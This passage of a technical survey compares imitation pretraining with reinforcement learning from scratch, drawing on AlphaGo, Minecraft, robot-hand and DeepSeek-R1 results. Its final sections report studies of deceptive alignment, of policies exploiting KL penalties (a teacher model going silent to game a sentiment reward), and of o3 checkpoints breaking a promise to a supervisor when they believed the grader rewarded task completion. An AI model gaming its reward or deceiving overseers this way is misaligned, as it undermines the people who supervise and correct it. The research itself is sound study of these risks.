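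Sun and Song (2026) report a less favourable result for the same method. On two longer tasks, moving an object between two arms and hanging a tool on a frame, the method collapsed, as did EXPO, which also edits a clone's actions. DSRL kept the clone's initial skill but learned more slowly. Sun and Song's method, DICE-RL, did best on all four tasks in their comparison. On the tool task, it raised success from 45% to over 90% in about 2,000 episodes, starting from a clone trained on 50 demonstrations.

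DICE-RL penalises large corrections, except in states where the critic's estimate for the corrected action is at least as high as for the clone's and does not exceed the returns observed from that state. The second condition prevents the policy from exploiting an overoptimistic critic. Sun and Song think the other two methods may have failed because they lack such a penalty.

The two papers do not necessarily conflict. Ankile and colleagues used 300 to 1,000 demonstrations per simulated task, while Sun and Song used 20 to 50, so Sun and Song's clones had more errors to correct. Each group also found that its own method performed better, and it probably knew best how to tune that method. An unpenalised correction is a reasonable first attempt when the clone is fairly good and the task is short. For longer tasks or weaker clones, a selective penalty seems worth the extra work.

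Keeping the corrections small also limits what the robot can learn. Ankile and colleagues note that their method cannot discover a strategy fundamentally different from the clone's. If the clone always grasps a cup by its rim, the correction can improve that grasp but is unlikely to teach the robot to use the handle instead.

### Which methods change the final optimum

| Method | Best policy at the end of training |
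|---|---|
| New critic trained before the policy changes | Best for the true reward |
| Demonstrations in the replay buffer, with true rewards | Best for the true reward |
| KL penalty or EWC at fixed strength | Shifted towards the initial policy |
| Cloning loss at fixed strength | Shifted towards the demonstrator |
| Any of these penalties, faded to zero | Best for the true reward |
| Discriminator's reward at fixed weight | Usually shifted towards the demonstrator |
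| Growing limit on distance from the demonstrator | Best for the true reward, once the limit is wide enough |
| Small correction to a frozen policy | Best that the correction can reach |

Training may not find the best policy for the true reward, even when the objective favours it. The agent can use up its allotted practice if the imitation penalty fades too slowly, or lose the imitated skill if it fades too fast.

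## Measuring whether imitation first was worth it

Imitation pretraining can be a worse choice than reinforcement learning from a random start, even when the pretrained policy starts with a high score and improves quickly on the true reward. The imitation stage may have used more training than it saved, or it may have led the policy towards a kind of solution that fine-tuning could not move it away from. Detecting either problem requires a comparison with the alternatives.

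### A fair comparison

The comparison needs four procedures:

- reinforcement learning on the true reward from a random start
- imitation alone
- behavioural cloning, then fine-tuning
- adversarial imitation, then fine-tuning

Comparing imitation followed by fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from a random start measures what imitation adds, and comparing it with imitation alone measures what fine-tuning adds. Adversarial imitation also has to beat cloning, which needs no environment steps. All four procedures should use the same network and true reward, and receive about the same tuning effort. They should not be compared by their scores on a learned reward, which would favour the policies trained on it.

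Every environment step counts toward the total, including those used for adversarial imitation and for training a new critic. If the demonstrator is a program trained for the purpose, its training steps count too. Hours of human demonstration can't be converted into steps at a fixed rate, so they should be reported separately.

The results should include both the number of steps to reach a chosen score and the final score once the learning curves flatten, because starting with imitation can improve one and worsen the other compared with training from scratch.

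Several random seeds are essential when reward is rare, because runs tend to either succeed or fail completely. Suppose 30% of runs from a random start find the reward. Three runs will all fail with probability 0.7³, or 34%, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the task is impossible without demonstrations. With ten runs, the probability falls to 3%.

The following figures are invented. A simulated robot arm practises one task for up to 60 million steps, and the target is a success rate of 90%.

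| Procedure | Steps before fine-tuning | Success at that point | Further steps to 90% | Total steps to 90% | Success at 60 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 0 | 0% | 30 million | 30 million | 97% |
| Cloning alone | 0 | 40% | – | – | 40% |
| Cloning, then fine-tuning | 0 | 40% | 18 million | 18 million | 96% |
| Adversarial imitation, then fine-tuning | 25 million | 70% | 10 million | 35 million | 94% |

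Counting all training steps, the policy pretrained with adversarial imitation needs 5 million more than the randomly initialized one, and its final performance is slightly lower. A graph that begins at the switch to the true reward would omit the pretraining steps and show it learning three times as fast.

Reusing the adversarial policy can change which method needs the fewest steps. If the same policy can serve as the start for n similar tasks, the total is 25 + 10n million steps, compared with 30n million for random starts and 18n million for cloning. The total is lower than for random starts with two or more tasks, and lower than for cloning with four or more.

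### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo is the classic success of the two-stage procedure, but at the time there was no comparison with training from a random start. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted 57.0% of expert moves in held-out positions. They then fine-tuned it in games against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The fine-tuned network won more than 80% of its games against the network trained only by imitation. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11% against Pachi.

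The finished AlphaGo program nevertheless used the cloned network to suggest moves, because it worked better than the fine-tuned network in the program's tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Fine-tuning still helped, because games between copies of the fine-tuned network provided better training data for the network that judged positions. Two policies should therefore be compared inside the system that will use them.

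DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero a year and a half after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero skipped the human games, starting from random weights and playing only against itself. At each turn, a tree search with 1,600 simulations found a better move than the network would have chosen alone, and the network then learned to predict that move and the winner of the game.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared a self-taught player with a network of the same design trained to imitate human players. The imitator was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player defeated it within 24 hours of training.

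That experiment compares a random start with imitation alone. The closest test of imitation followed by reinforcement learning is AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 4,858 for Master, and won their match 89 games to 11. However, Master also kept hand-designed inputs and an older way of evaluating positions, so the result does not show how much starting from human games weakened it.

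AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 victory over the version that had beaten Lee Sedol is even weaker evidence about human data, because the two programs also had different network designs. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the design each added about 600 Elo points.

Go also suits a random start unusually well. Every game has a winner, so two equally weak players each win about half of their games, and returns differ from the start of training. The rules also provide a perfect simulator. AlphaGo Zero's first run took three days and 4.9 million games, which at about 150 moves per game required more than a trillion search simulations. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess and shogi in the same way, and board games like these no longer need a first stage of training on human games.

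### Minecraft from a random start

In the Minecraft experiments of Baker and colleagues, fine-tuning ran for about 1.3 million episodes, or 14 billion frames, equivalent to 22 years of play. A random start earned almost no reward. The policy cloned from all the videos reached a reward of about 13, and the one with additional cloning on early-game videos reached 25.

The policy that earned a reward of 13 learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces but never to smelt iron. Baker and colleagues think it was too unlikely to try smelting even when it had the materials. Additional cloning fixed this, and the resulting agent also found diamonds in almost 20% of episodes, compared with 15% for human players with the same goal.

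Fine-tuning the better policy without a KL penalty stalled after about 100,000 episodes, when the agent could make only wooden planks, sticks and crafting tables. A researcher who left the penalty out of the comparison would have blamed the initial policy for a fault in the fine-tuning.

Choosing the starting policy by its score before reinforcement learning would also have meant picking the wrong one. Cloning on recordings of contractors building houses raised the number of crafting tables made 213-fold, while cloning on early-game videos raised it only 2.5-fold. But in preliminary experiments, the early-game policy did better after reinforcement learning.

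In 2023, DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data. It had simplified controls and could break blocks faster, whereas Baker and colleagues' agent had to use a virtual mouse and keyboard 20 times a second. How rare a reward is therefore depends on the interface as well as the task, and someone who can redesign the interface may need fewer demonstrations or none.

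### Robot hands and the cost of the demonstrator

*Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) measured the benefit of cloning on a simulated five-fingered hand with 24 joints. Its method, DAPG, first trains a policy to imitate 25 demonstrations per task, then fine-tunes it with a reward given only for completing the task and a cloning term that fades over time. The paper compares DAPG with policies that started from random weights and were trained on either the same sparse reward or a detailed, hand-designed one. The table gives the hours of simulated robot time needed to reach 90% success.

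| Task | DAPG, sparse reward | Random start, detailed reward | Random start, sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a ball | 5.8 | 98 | Never |
| Hammering a nail | 6.1 | 50 | Never |
| Opening a door | 4.7 | 16.2 | Never |
| Turning a pen | 3.3 | 96 | 322 |

On three tasks, reinforcement learning from a random start never earned the sparse reward, so it had nothing to learn from. Cloning alone usually failed too. For example, the cloned policy could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail. Cloning followed by reinforcement learning succeeded on these tasks, which is strong evidence for the two-stage procedure.

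DAPG learned between 3.5 and 29 times as fast as reinforcement learning with the detailed reward. The paper's text reports a speed-up of almost 30 for the ball task, but by its own figures the factor is 17 for that task and 29 for the pen task.

The pen result also leaves out the time spent training the policy that gave the demonstrations. People found the pen too hard to demonstrate in virtual reality, so Rajeswaran and colleagues used a policy they had trained with reinforcement learning on a detailed reward. If that training took as long as the 96-hour run in the table, the whole procedure took about 99 hours and saved no time. The other three tasks used human demonstrators, so they do not have this problem.

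Besides learning faster, the policies trained with demonstrations moved more naturally. On the ball task, the policy also coped better when the size or weight of the ball changed. Because DAPG adds a cloning term that fades during reinforcement learning, it is impossible to say how much of any gain came from the initial policy alone.

Later work confirmed the approach but found a smaller speed-up on real hardware. In *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), 20 demonstrations per task roughly halved the learning time of real robot hands. The hands could learn those tasks, such as turning a valve, from a random start, so demonstrations helped less. *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy* (2022) reports that methods using cloning followed by reinforcement learning, including DAPG, had high success rates on all its simulated tasks.

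### Adversarial pretraining for simulated characters

The clearest case of adversarial imitation followed by a task reward is *ASE* (2022), short for adversarial skill embeddings. It trains a simulated humanoid with a sword and shield in three steps:

1. Train a low-level policy against a discriminator, using about 30 minutes of recorded human motion. The policy also receives a skill code, and it earns the bonus for recognisable codes that counters mode dropping.
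2. Freeze the low-level policy and the discriminator.
3. For each new task, train a high-level policy that chooses a skill code six times a second. Its reward is 0.9 times the task reward plus 0.1 times the discriminator's reward.

The table gives the average task return on a scale from 0 to 1, over three training runs.

| Task | Random start | ASE | ASE without the skill bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
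| Touch a point with the sword | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Move at a given speed | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Walk in one direction while facing another | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Go to a location | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Knock over a target | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

Training from a random start scored higher on four of the five tasks, because the policy could use any movement that earned reward. On the last two tasks, the character flung itself towards the target with erratic, energetic movements that animators would not want. The task reward did not measure natural movement, so judged by reward alone, pretraining looks like a mistake on most tasks. When the way a character moves matters, it needs to be measured separately.

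The last column shows that the benefit depends heavily on how the first stage is done. Without the skill bonus, the low-level policy learned fewer distinct movements, so the high-level policy had fewer to choose from.

Pretraining took more than 10 billion samples, equivalent to about ten years of simulated time, and ran for ten days on one graphics processor. According to *ASE*, training from a random start tends to need more samples per task because balance and walking have to be learned again each time. This comparison appears to leave out the pretraining, which adds about 2 billion samples per task when shared among five tasks, but only about 100 million for a studio with a hundred tasks.

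### DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero

For language models, the closest counterpart to AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero is a pair of reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, both described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1-Zero went directly from a pretrained base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and for the right format. R1 first learned from a few thousand worked solutions, which DeepSeek calls cold-start data, and then went through reinforcement learning, more supervised training, and a second round of reinforcement learning.

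| Test | R1-Zero | After cold start | After first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (US mathematics competition) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

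In mathematics and science, R1 scored lower than R1-Zero after its first round of reinforcement learning, and on two of the three tests it never caught up. In programming and following instructions, it scored higher from the start. DeepSeek introduced the cold start mainly to make answers pleasant to read, since R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. As with the simulated humanoid, imitation supplied something that the reward for correct answers did not measure.

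The two runs differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the cold start. R1's reward included a term for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered the model's performance. R1-Zero's performance jumped after 8,200 training steps, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of its answers to about 65,000 tokens. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, the limit stayed at about 33,000.

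Training R1 also still required training R1-Zero, which generated the first drafts of the cold-start data. DeepSeek kept only correct and readable solutions, had people rewrite some of them in a conversational style, and used another model to rewrite the rest. The demonstrations therefore came from a policy trained without the cold-start stage, much like those for the simulated pen.

Early accounts made the cold start look more helpful than later ones did. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives R1-Zero's AIME score as 71.0%, which puts R1 almost 9 points ahead. The later version of DeepSeek's paper gives 77.9%, which reduces the lead to 2 points. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes that the first version included better performance among its reasons for the cold start. The later version describes the motivation as primarily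 product-driven.

AlphaGo Zero started from scratch, but R1-Zero started from a base model that had learned by imitation to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including many worked solutions and some answers written by other companies' models. The base model already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems. On a question where it had that chance of success, a group of 16 sampled answers would contain at least one right answer 93% of the time, so reinforcement learning had correct answers to reward from the beginning. R1-Zero shows that a second round of imitation can be unnecessary after a first one this large.

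Smaller models had more to gain from imitation. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, small models trained on R1's answers did better than small models trained directly with the same kind of reinforcement learning as R1. Imitation let the small models learn from a much stronger model, but it required training R1 first.

### Controlled studies of supervised training

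Studies since DeepSeek-R1 have varied the supervised stage more systematically and found that its benefit depends on the model and the data. Two of Qu's three small models needed examples of combined operations before reinforcement learning could improve them. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B gained nothing in the end from supervised training.

The content of the demonstrations can matter as much as their number. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes experiments on artificial reasoning tasks with two kinds of supervised data. Reinforcement learning generalised to unfamiliar problems when the supervised stage had taught separate basic skills, but poorly when it had taught complete solutions. However, Qu's results show that separate skills alone may not be enough.

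Two recent methods try to keep the model's answers varied during the supervised stage:

- In *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026), this raised the average score after reinforcement learning from 53.7% to 58.7%.
- *PriFT* reports a gain of 5 points over the best ordinary method for an 8-billion-parameter model, with an average of 47.7% after reinforcement learning.

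These figures compare two kinds of supervised training, so they show that the ordinary version could be improved, but not that a supervised stage was better than none.

Software errors have also distorted the comparison. Several methods that mix demonstrations into reinforcement learning, instead of using them in a separate first stage, were reported to outperform the two-stage procedure. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, describes a reanalysis that traced some of these gains to bugs in the training software. Once the bugs were fixed, the two-stage procedure did best. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) states the same conclusion in its title. An unexpectedly weak baseline therefore deserves as much checking as an unexpectedly strong new method.

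A fair comparison would also need a control for format. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* cites an experiment in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning scores. Such examples can teach a model to write out long solutions but not how to solve the problems. Training one model on real demonstrations and another on corrupted ones, then giving both the same reinforcement learning, would show how much the content contributes.

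Lost variety is only one possible reason that supervised training can do harm. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) focuses on plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning, and on restoring it before reinforcement learning begins. The two problems need different fixes, because sampling more answers would help with lost variety but not with a network that has become slow to learn.

### Adversarial imitation for language models

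In language models, most adversarial methods replace a missing true reward instead of preparing the model to train on one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out that only a limited set of tasks have answers a program can check. For an essay or medical advice, there may be good examples but no such check.

The methods differ in the data they need and in what the discriminator judges:

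| Method | Demonstrations | What the learned reward scores |
|---|---|---|
| R-AIRL | An expert's written reasoning | Steps of the reasoning |
| AIRL-S | Reasoning that led to correct answers | Steps of the reasoning |
| *Escaping the Verifier* | Questions with expert answers | The answer |

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents R-AIRL, a method that aims to avoid compounding errors by having the model write its own reasoning and inferring a reward for each part of it.

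In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), the model also writes its own reasoning, but the discriminator compares only the model's final answer with the expert's. The model can therefore train on ordinary question-and-answer datasets, which are much more common than records of expert reasoning. However, the discriminator may learn to recognise the expert's style instead of the quality of the answer.

AIRL-S comes closest to combining adversarial imitation with a true reward. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes it as training a discriminator on correct solutions and adding the discriminator's reward to a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer. AIRL-S therefore needs a way to check answers, both to select its demonstrations and to train the policy. When answers can be checked, the relevant baseline is reinforcement learning with the final-answer reward alone, using the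 same number of generated tokens.

DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies learn to exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning. Updating the discriminator alongside the policy can remove some exploits as they appear, but it brings back the problems of balancing the two and of shifting rewards.

A direct test of the two-stage procedure would start with three copies of one base model. One copy would receive supervised training, one adversarial imitation, and one neither. Each would then receive reinforcement learning on checkable answers until all three had used the same total amount of computation, including the computation used to generate tokens during adversarial imitation.

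### When the first stage pays for itself

The value of imitation depends first on how many steps an untrained policy needs to find any reward, and on how long those steps take. In the corridor of ten rooms, a guessing agent needs about 1.4 million steps on average for its first success. The simulator in *ASE* produced roughly 11,600 samples a second. At that speed, the first success would take two minutes, and demonstrations would hardly be worth collecting. A real robot that needed one second per door would take 16 days.

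With twenty rooms, even the simulator would need four years. Fast simulation removes the need for imitation only up to a certain difficulty, because each extra room multiplies the waiting time by four. The Minecraft agent and the hand tasks with sparse rewards were beyond that point. Demonstrations are not the only solution, since a detailed reward made the hand tasks learnable from a random start, and simplified controls did the same for collecting diamonds.

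Once a randomly initialized policy can find the reward, the limits of the demonstrations matter more. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences of professional Go, but later chose previously unknown variations more often. A policy that starts from human games gives such moves a low probability, so it may take longer to find them. DeepSeek left out supervised training for R1-Zero because it expected human patterns of reasoning to restrict exploration in a similar way. Neither project tested this with an otherwise identical run, so the size of the effect is unknown. Pretraining that keeps rare actions possible, such as posterior cloning, should reduce it.

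A short trial can often show whether imitation pretraining is worthwhile before anyone collects demonstrations. Running an untrained policy for as many episodes as the budget allows shows whether it ever earns a reward. If it does in several runs, reinforcement learning from a random start is a strong alternative and worth a full run. If it never does, the next options are a simpler interface, a more detailed reward and a small set of demonstrations, starting with whichever takes the least work.

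## What imitation first does and does not do for safety

Imitation pretraining may also affect how safe the finished agent is. An imitator rarely does anything that no demonstrator would do, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earns reward, including behaviour nobody wanted. Suppose engineers reward a simulated robot only for how far it gets from its starting point. Some high-reward policies exploit errors in the physics simulation to launch the robot across the map. A policy cloned from recordings of people walking is much more likely to fall over than to exploit those errors.

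### The argument that imitators are safe

Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* applies this argument to the most serious case, an AI that gains total control over humanity and then causes or allows human extinction. No human has ever had such control, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A program that behaved this way would be a terrible imitation of a person, whereas training pushes an imitator towards behaviour indistinguishable from a person's.

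Cohen and Hutter answer six objections. One, from David Krueger, is that "achieve X as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a person would", so a learner that prefers simple explanations may wrongly settle on the first. They reply that the first rule doesn't fit the data, because even people who work very hard at something don't take over the world first to make sure of it, and that an advanced learner would notice the difference.

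Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that a program able to simulate a person's planning must contain a planner, which might find that controlling people serves its ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that computing a plan does not carry it out. The imitator plans only to predict what a person would do next, and it outputs that prediction.

Cohen and Hutter find deceptive alignment the hardest objection to dismiss completely. In their version, adapted from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, a network might contain a goal-directed part that imitates well during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues its own goal afterwards. They reply that imitation gives such a part no reason to believe that the world continues after the next training update. They also argue that its only useful job during training would be to approve the output of the part that predicts human behaviour. A constant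 "yes" would do that job equally well, so further training should gradually remove the goal-directed part. They concede that this last point is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture.

Even if every reply succeeds, the argument only rules out harm on a larger scale than any person has ever caused. An imitator of people can still lie or write malware, because people do. The argument also depends on who the demonstrators are. Many demonstrations come from policies trained with reinforcement learning, such as the experts in most of the simulated robot experiments, and an imitator can copy whatever exploits those policies learned. An imitator in an unfamiliar state may also behave unlike any demonstrator. The resulting errors tend to be clumsy rather than deliberate, but they can still injure someone if, for example, the imitator is flying a drone.

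Cohen and Hutter do not extend their conclusion about imitation to the reinforcement learning stage. They consider long-term planning agents, including those trained with reinforcement learning, a real extinction risk. They want regulators to restrict these agents without burdening imitators. Fine-tuning an imitator on a long-term goal could turn it into such an agent.

### Whether a good start means less reinforcement learning

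A more modest argument is that a good imitator needs less reinforcement learning, which leaves fewer opportunities for unwanted behaviour to develop. This is plausible for a single task with a fixed target, but less so when developers want the most capable agent they can get.

A fair safety comparison between agents trained with more and less reinforcement learning holds their capability equal. A developer who cuts back on reinforcement learning may need a more knowledgeable model to do the same work, and that model brings its own risks. Some of the skills that reinforcement learning teaches, such as carrying out long tasks without help, also make the agent useful, so the developer would have to teach them another way. A better imitator also gives anyone who later fine-tunes it a better starting point.

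The kind of reward may matter more than the amount of training. A reward for a distant outcome reinforces any route to that outcome, including strategies that people don't understand. Imitation can enable this riskier kind of reinforcement learning by making distant rewards learnable, as it did in Minecraft. If people instead review and rate whole episodes, strange strategies are less likely to be rewarded, although the agent may learn to flatter its reviewers.

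Developers of large language models have not used good starting policies to do less reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning now uses more computing power than pretraining on balance, according to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026). Beam, one recent model, was pretrained on 6,144 chips in under four weeks. Its reinforcement learning then took four weeks on about 10,500 chips of the same type, at least 1.7 times as much chip time.

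### How fine-tuning changes imitated behaviour

Fine-tuning on the true reward can undo the imitator's good behaviour, because that reward may not match what the designers want. Where the two differ, fine-tuning moves the policy towards the reward. The Minecraft agent's "phantom crafting" is one example of such a mismatch, and the simulated characters that flung themselves at their targets are another.

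*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) confirms that a language model's behaviour after supervised training helps to predict its behaviour after reinforcement learning, but finds that the frequency of a behaviour can change dramatically. Predictions improved when they also took into account how strongly the reward favoured each behaviour. The report's formula for GRPO says that one batch changes a behaviour's log-weight by

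k · p · A,

where p is the share of sampled answers that show the behaviour, A is their average advantage (how far their reward lies above the group's mean, in standard deviations) and k is a constant of the training recipe. If answers with the behaviour score g standard deviations higher than answers without it, A equals (1 − p)g. The log-odds of the behaviour then grow in proportion to g · p(1 − p).

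Imitation influences p, and the true reward determines g. With g held constant, an exploit that starts in 1% of answers takes about 8 times as many batches to reach 50% as one that starts in 10%, and one that starts in 0.1% takes about 76 times as many. Imitation can therefore delay an exploit for a long time, perhaps until after training has ended, but the exploit keeps becoming more common while g is positive. Rare behaviours can also appear many times in a large run. Beam's reinforcement learning used over 100 million sampled episodes, enough for a one-in-a-million behaviour to appear about 100 times.

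Imitation has a more lasting influence on choices that don't affect the reward. Suppose two ways of solving a task earn the same reward, and the initial policy uses one in 30% of attempts and the other in 10%. Both have the same positive advantage over failing, but the more common one has a larger p, so its weight grows faster and its lead increases. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes the same effect in simulations. If the demonstrations show an honest way of doing the task and dishonesty earns no extra reward, fine-tuning may make the honest way more dominant. A bad habit in the demonstrations can become more common in the same way.

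### Why a KL penalty may not prevent exploitation

A KL penalty keeps the fine-tuned policy near the imitator, but this may not preserve the imitator's safety, because the imitator only approximates the demonstrator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* how reinforcement learning can exploit the difference between the two.

Suppose the demonstrator never takes a certain action, and the imitator takes it 0.1% of the time. The imitation is excellent, with a KL divergence from demonstrator to imitator of only 0.001. A fine-tuned policy that takes the action 1% of the time is also close to the imitator, with a KL divergence from policy to imitator of 0.014. But the KL divergence from this policy to the demonstrator is infinite, because the demonstrator never takes the action.

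Their main theorem is about an idealised imitator that considers every explanation of the demonstrations a computer could run, and gives shorter programs more weight. The proof works roughly as follows:

1. Take any program that explains the demonstrator's behaviour. Add an instruction to switch to maximising reward after some event E that has never happened.
2. The altered program fits the demonstrations exactly as well as the original, because E does not occur in them.
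3. If the instruction takes Δ extra bits, the imitator gives the altered program at least 2⁻ᐞ times the original's weight, writing the exponent as minus Δ.
4. Once E happens, a policy that maximises reward therefore pays a total KL cost of at most about Δ bits, however long it continues.

An altered program that is 20 bits longer than the original has about a millionth of its weight. The total KL penalty is still only 20 bits, or about 13.9 nats (natural-logarithm units), which a large enough reward easily outweighs. More demonstrations hardly help, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

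This result shows a conflict between safety and coverage. Posterior behavioural cloning is designed to keep actions possible where the demonstrations leave doubt, so that reinforcement learning can find better behaviour, but this also leaves room for it to find exploits.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model. They fine-tuned a policy to play a teacher in a chat, while the unchanged model played the student. Another model scored the student's replies for positive sentiment, and this score was the reward. They set a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats on the policy's KL divergence from the original model over the whole chat, instead of using an ordinary penalty. A limit of 10 nats allows the policy to always do something that the original model does in about one of every 22,000 chats.

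With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to reply with nothing too, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Switching to silence used much of the teacher's KL allowance, but staying silent then used little more. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher went silent only some of the time. Making the chats longer under the same limit did not weaken the effect, and in the 20-nat case it made silence more frequent. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's transcripts to the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat policy's in 85%.

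A silent teacher is not dangerous, and Mixtral is far from the ideal imitator in the theorem. The experiment also doesn't establish the theorem's assumption that reward-maximising policies are generally simple. But it does support the claim that a policy can incur a KL penalty once, when it switches to simple, non-human behaviour, and then continue with almost no further penalty. This is a reason to track the total divergence over an episode, as well as the average per token, when using a KL penalty for safety.

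In robotics, the penalty can fail in the opposite direction. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) examines cloned policies whose actions follow a normal distribution. Far from the demonstrations, the clone's standard deviation can shrink towards zero even though its average action is poor. If the new policy has the same standard deviation σ as the clone and its average action differs by d, the divergence is d²/(2σ²). For d = 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 when σ is 0.1 and 5,000 when σ is 0.001. When σ is this small, the penalty pulls the robot towards the clone's poor action, perhaps away from a safe recovery. A clone with more realistic uncertainty avoids this, but it also constrains reinforcement learning less in unfamiliar states.

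Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as the reference policy. It gives each action the lowest probability that the action has under any sufficiently plausible explanation of the demonstrator, and it asks a person for help with whatever probability remains unassigned. If two plausible explanations give a pair of actions probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), the imitator uses (0.8, 0.1) and asks for help 10% of the time. When the true explanation is among the plausible ones, an action the demonstrator would never take gets a probability of zero. A limit on the divergence from this imitator then also limits the divergence from the demonstrator.

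Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. An ensemble of networks might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a mistake could be catastrophic. The method would also rule out good strategies that no demonstrator would plausibly use, so making the system safer would also make it perform somewhat worse.

### Whether fine-tuned models pursue the reward itself

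Reinforcement learning may also change what a model is trying to achieve. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves like one that shares their intentions, so ordinary tests cannot tell them apart.

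The researchers separated them by giving models false beliefs:

1. Write thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, about a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another party prefers the opposite. The other party is the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, EU law.
2. Train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
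3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare their behaviour. The more it follows the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model is.

The documents never describe how AI models behave, so a model cannot produce the difference just by copying them.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They began with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more often, while their choices in conflicts between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

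They then tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. Each figure is based on about 300 attempts.

| Belief about the grader | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| It rewards completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| It rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed a similar pattern. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to the model's rate before it had seen any of the documents. So the model changed mainly by becoming honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, which suggests that its honesty could disappear if that belief changed.

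Checks on models with known tendencies mostly support the method. After training that taught gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, the grader's influence on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The method was less reliable for a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

All four o3 checkpoints came from within the reinforcement learning run, so the study does not compare them with the imitator the run started from. Safety training might also change the result. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers therefore doesn't always make a model measurably more reward-seeking. The two models and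 their training differ in too many ways to identify why the results differ.

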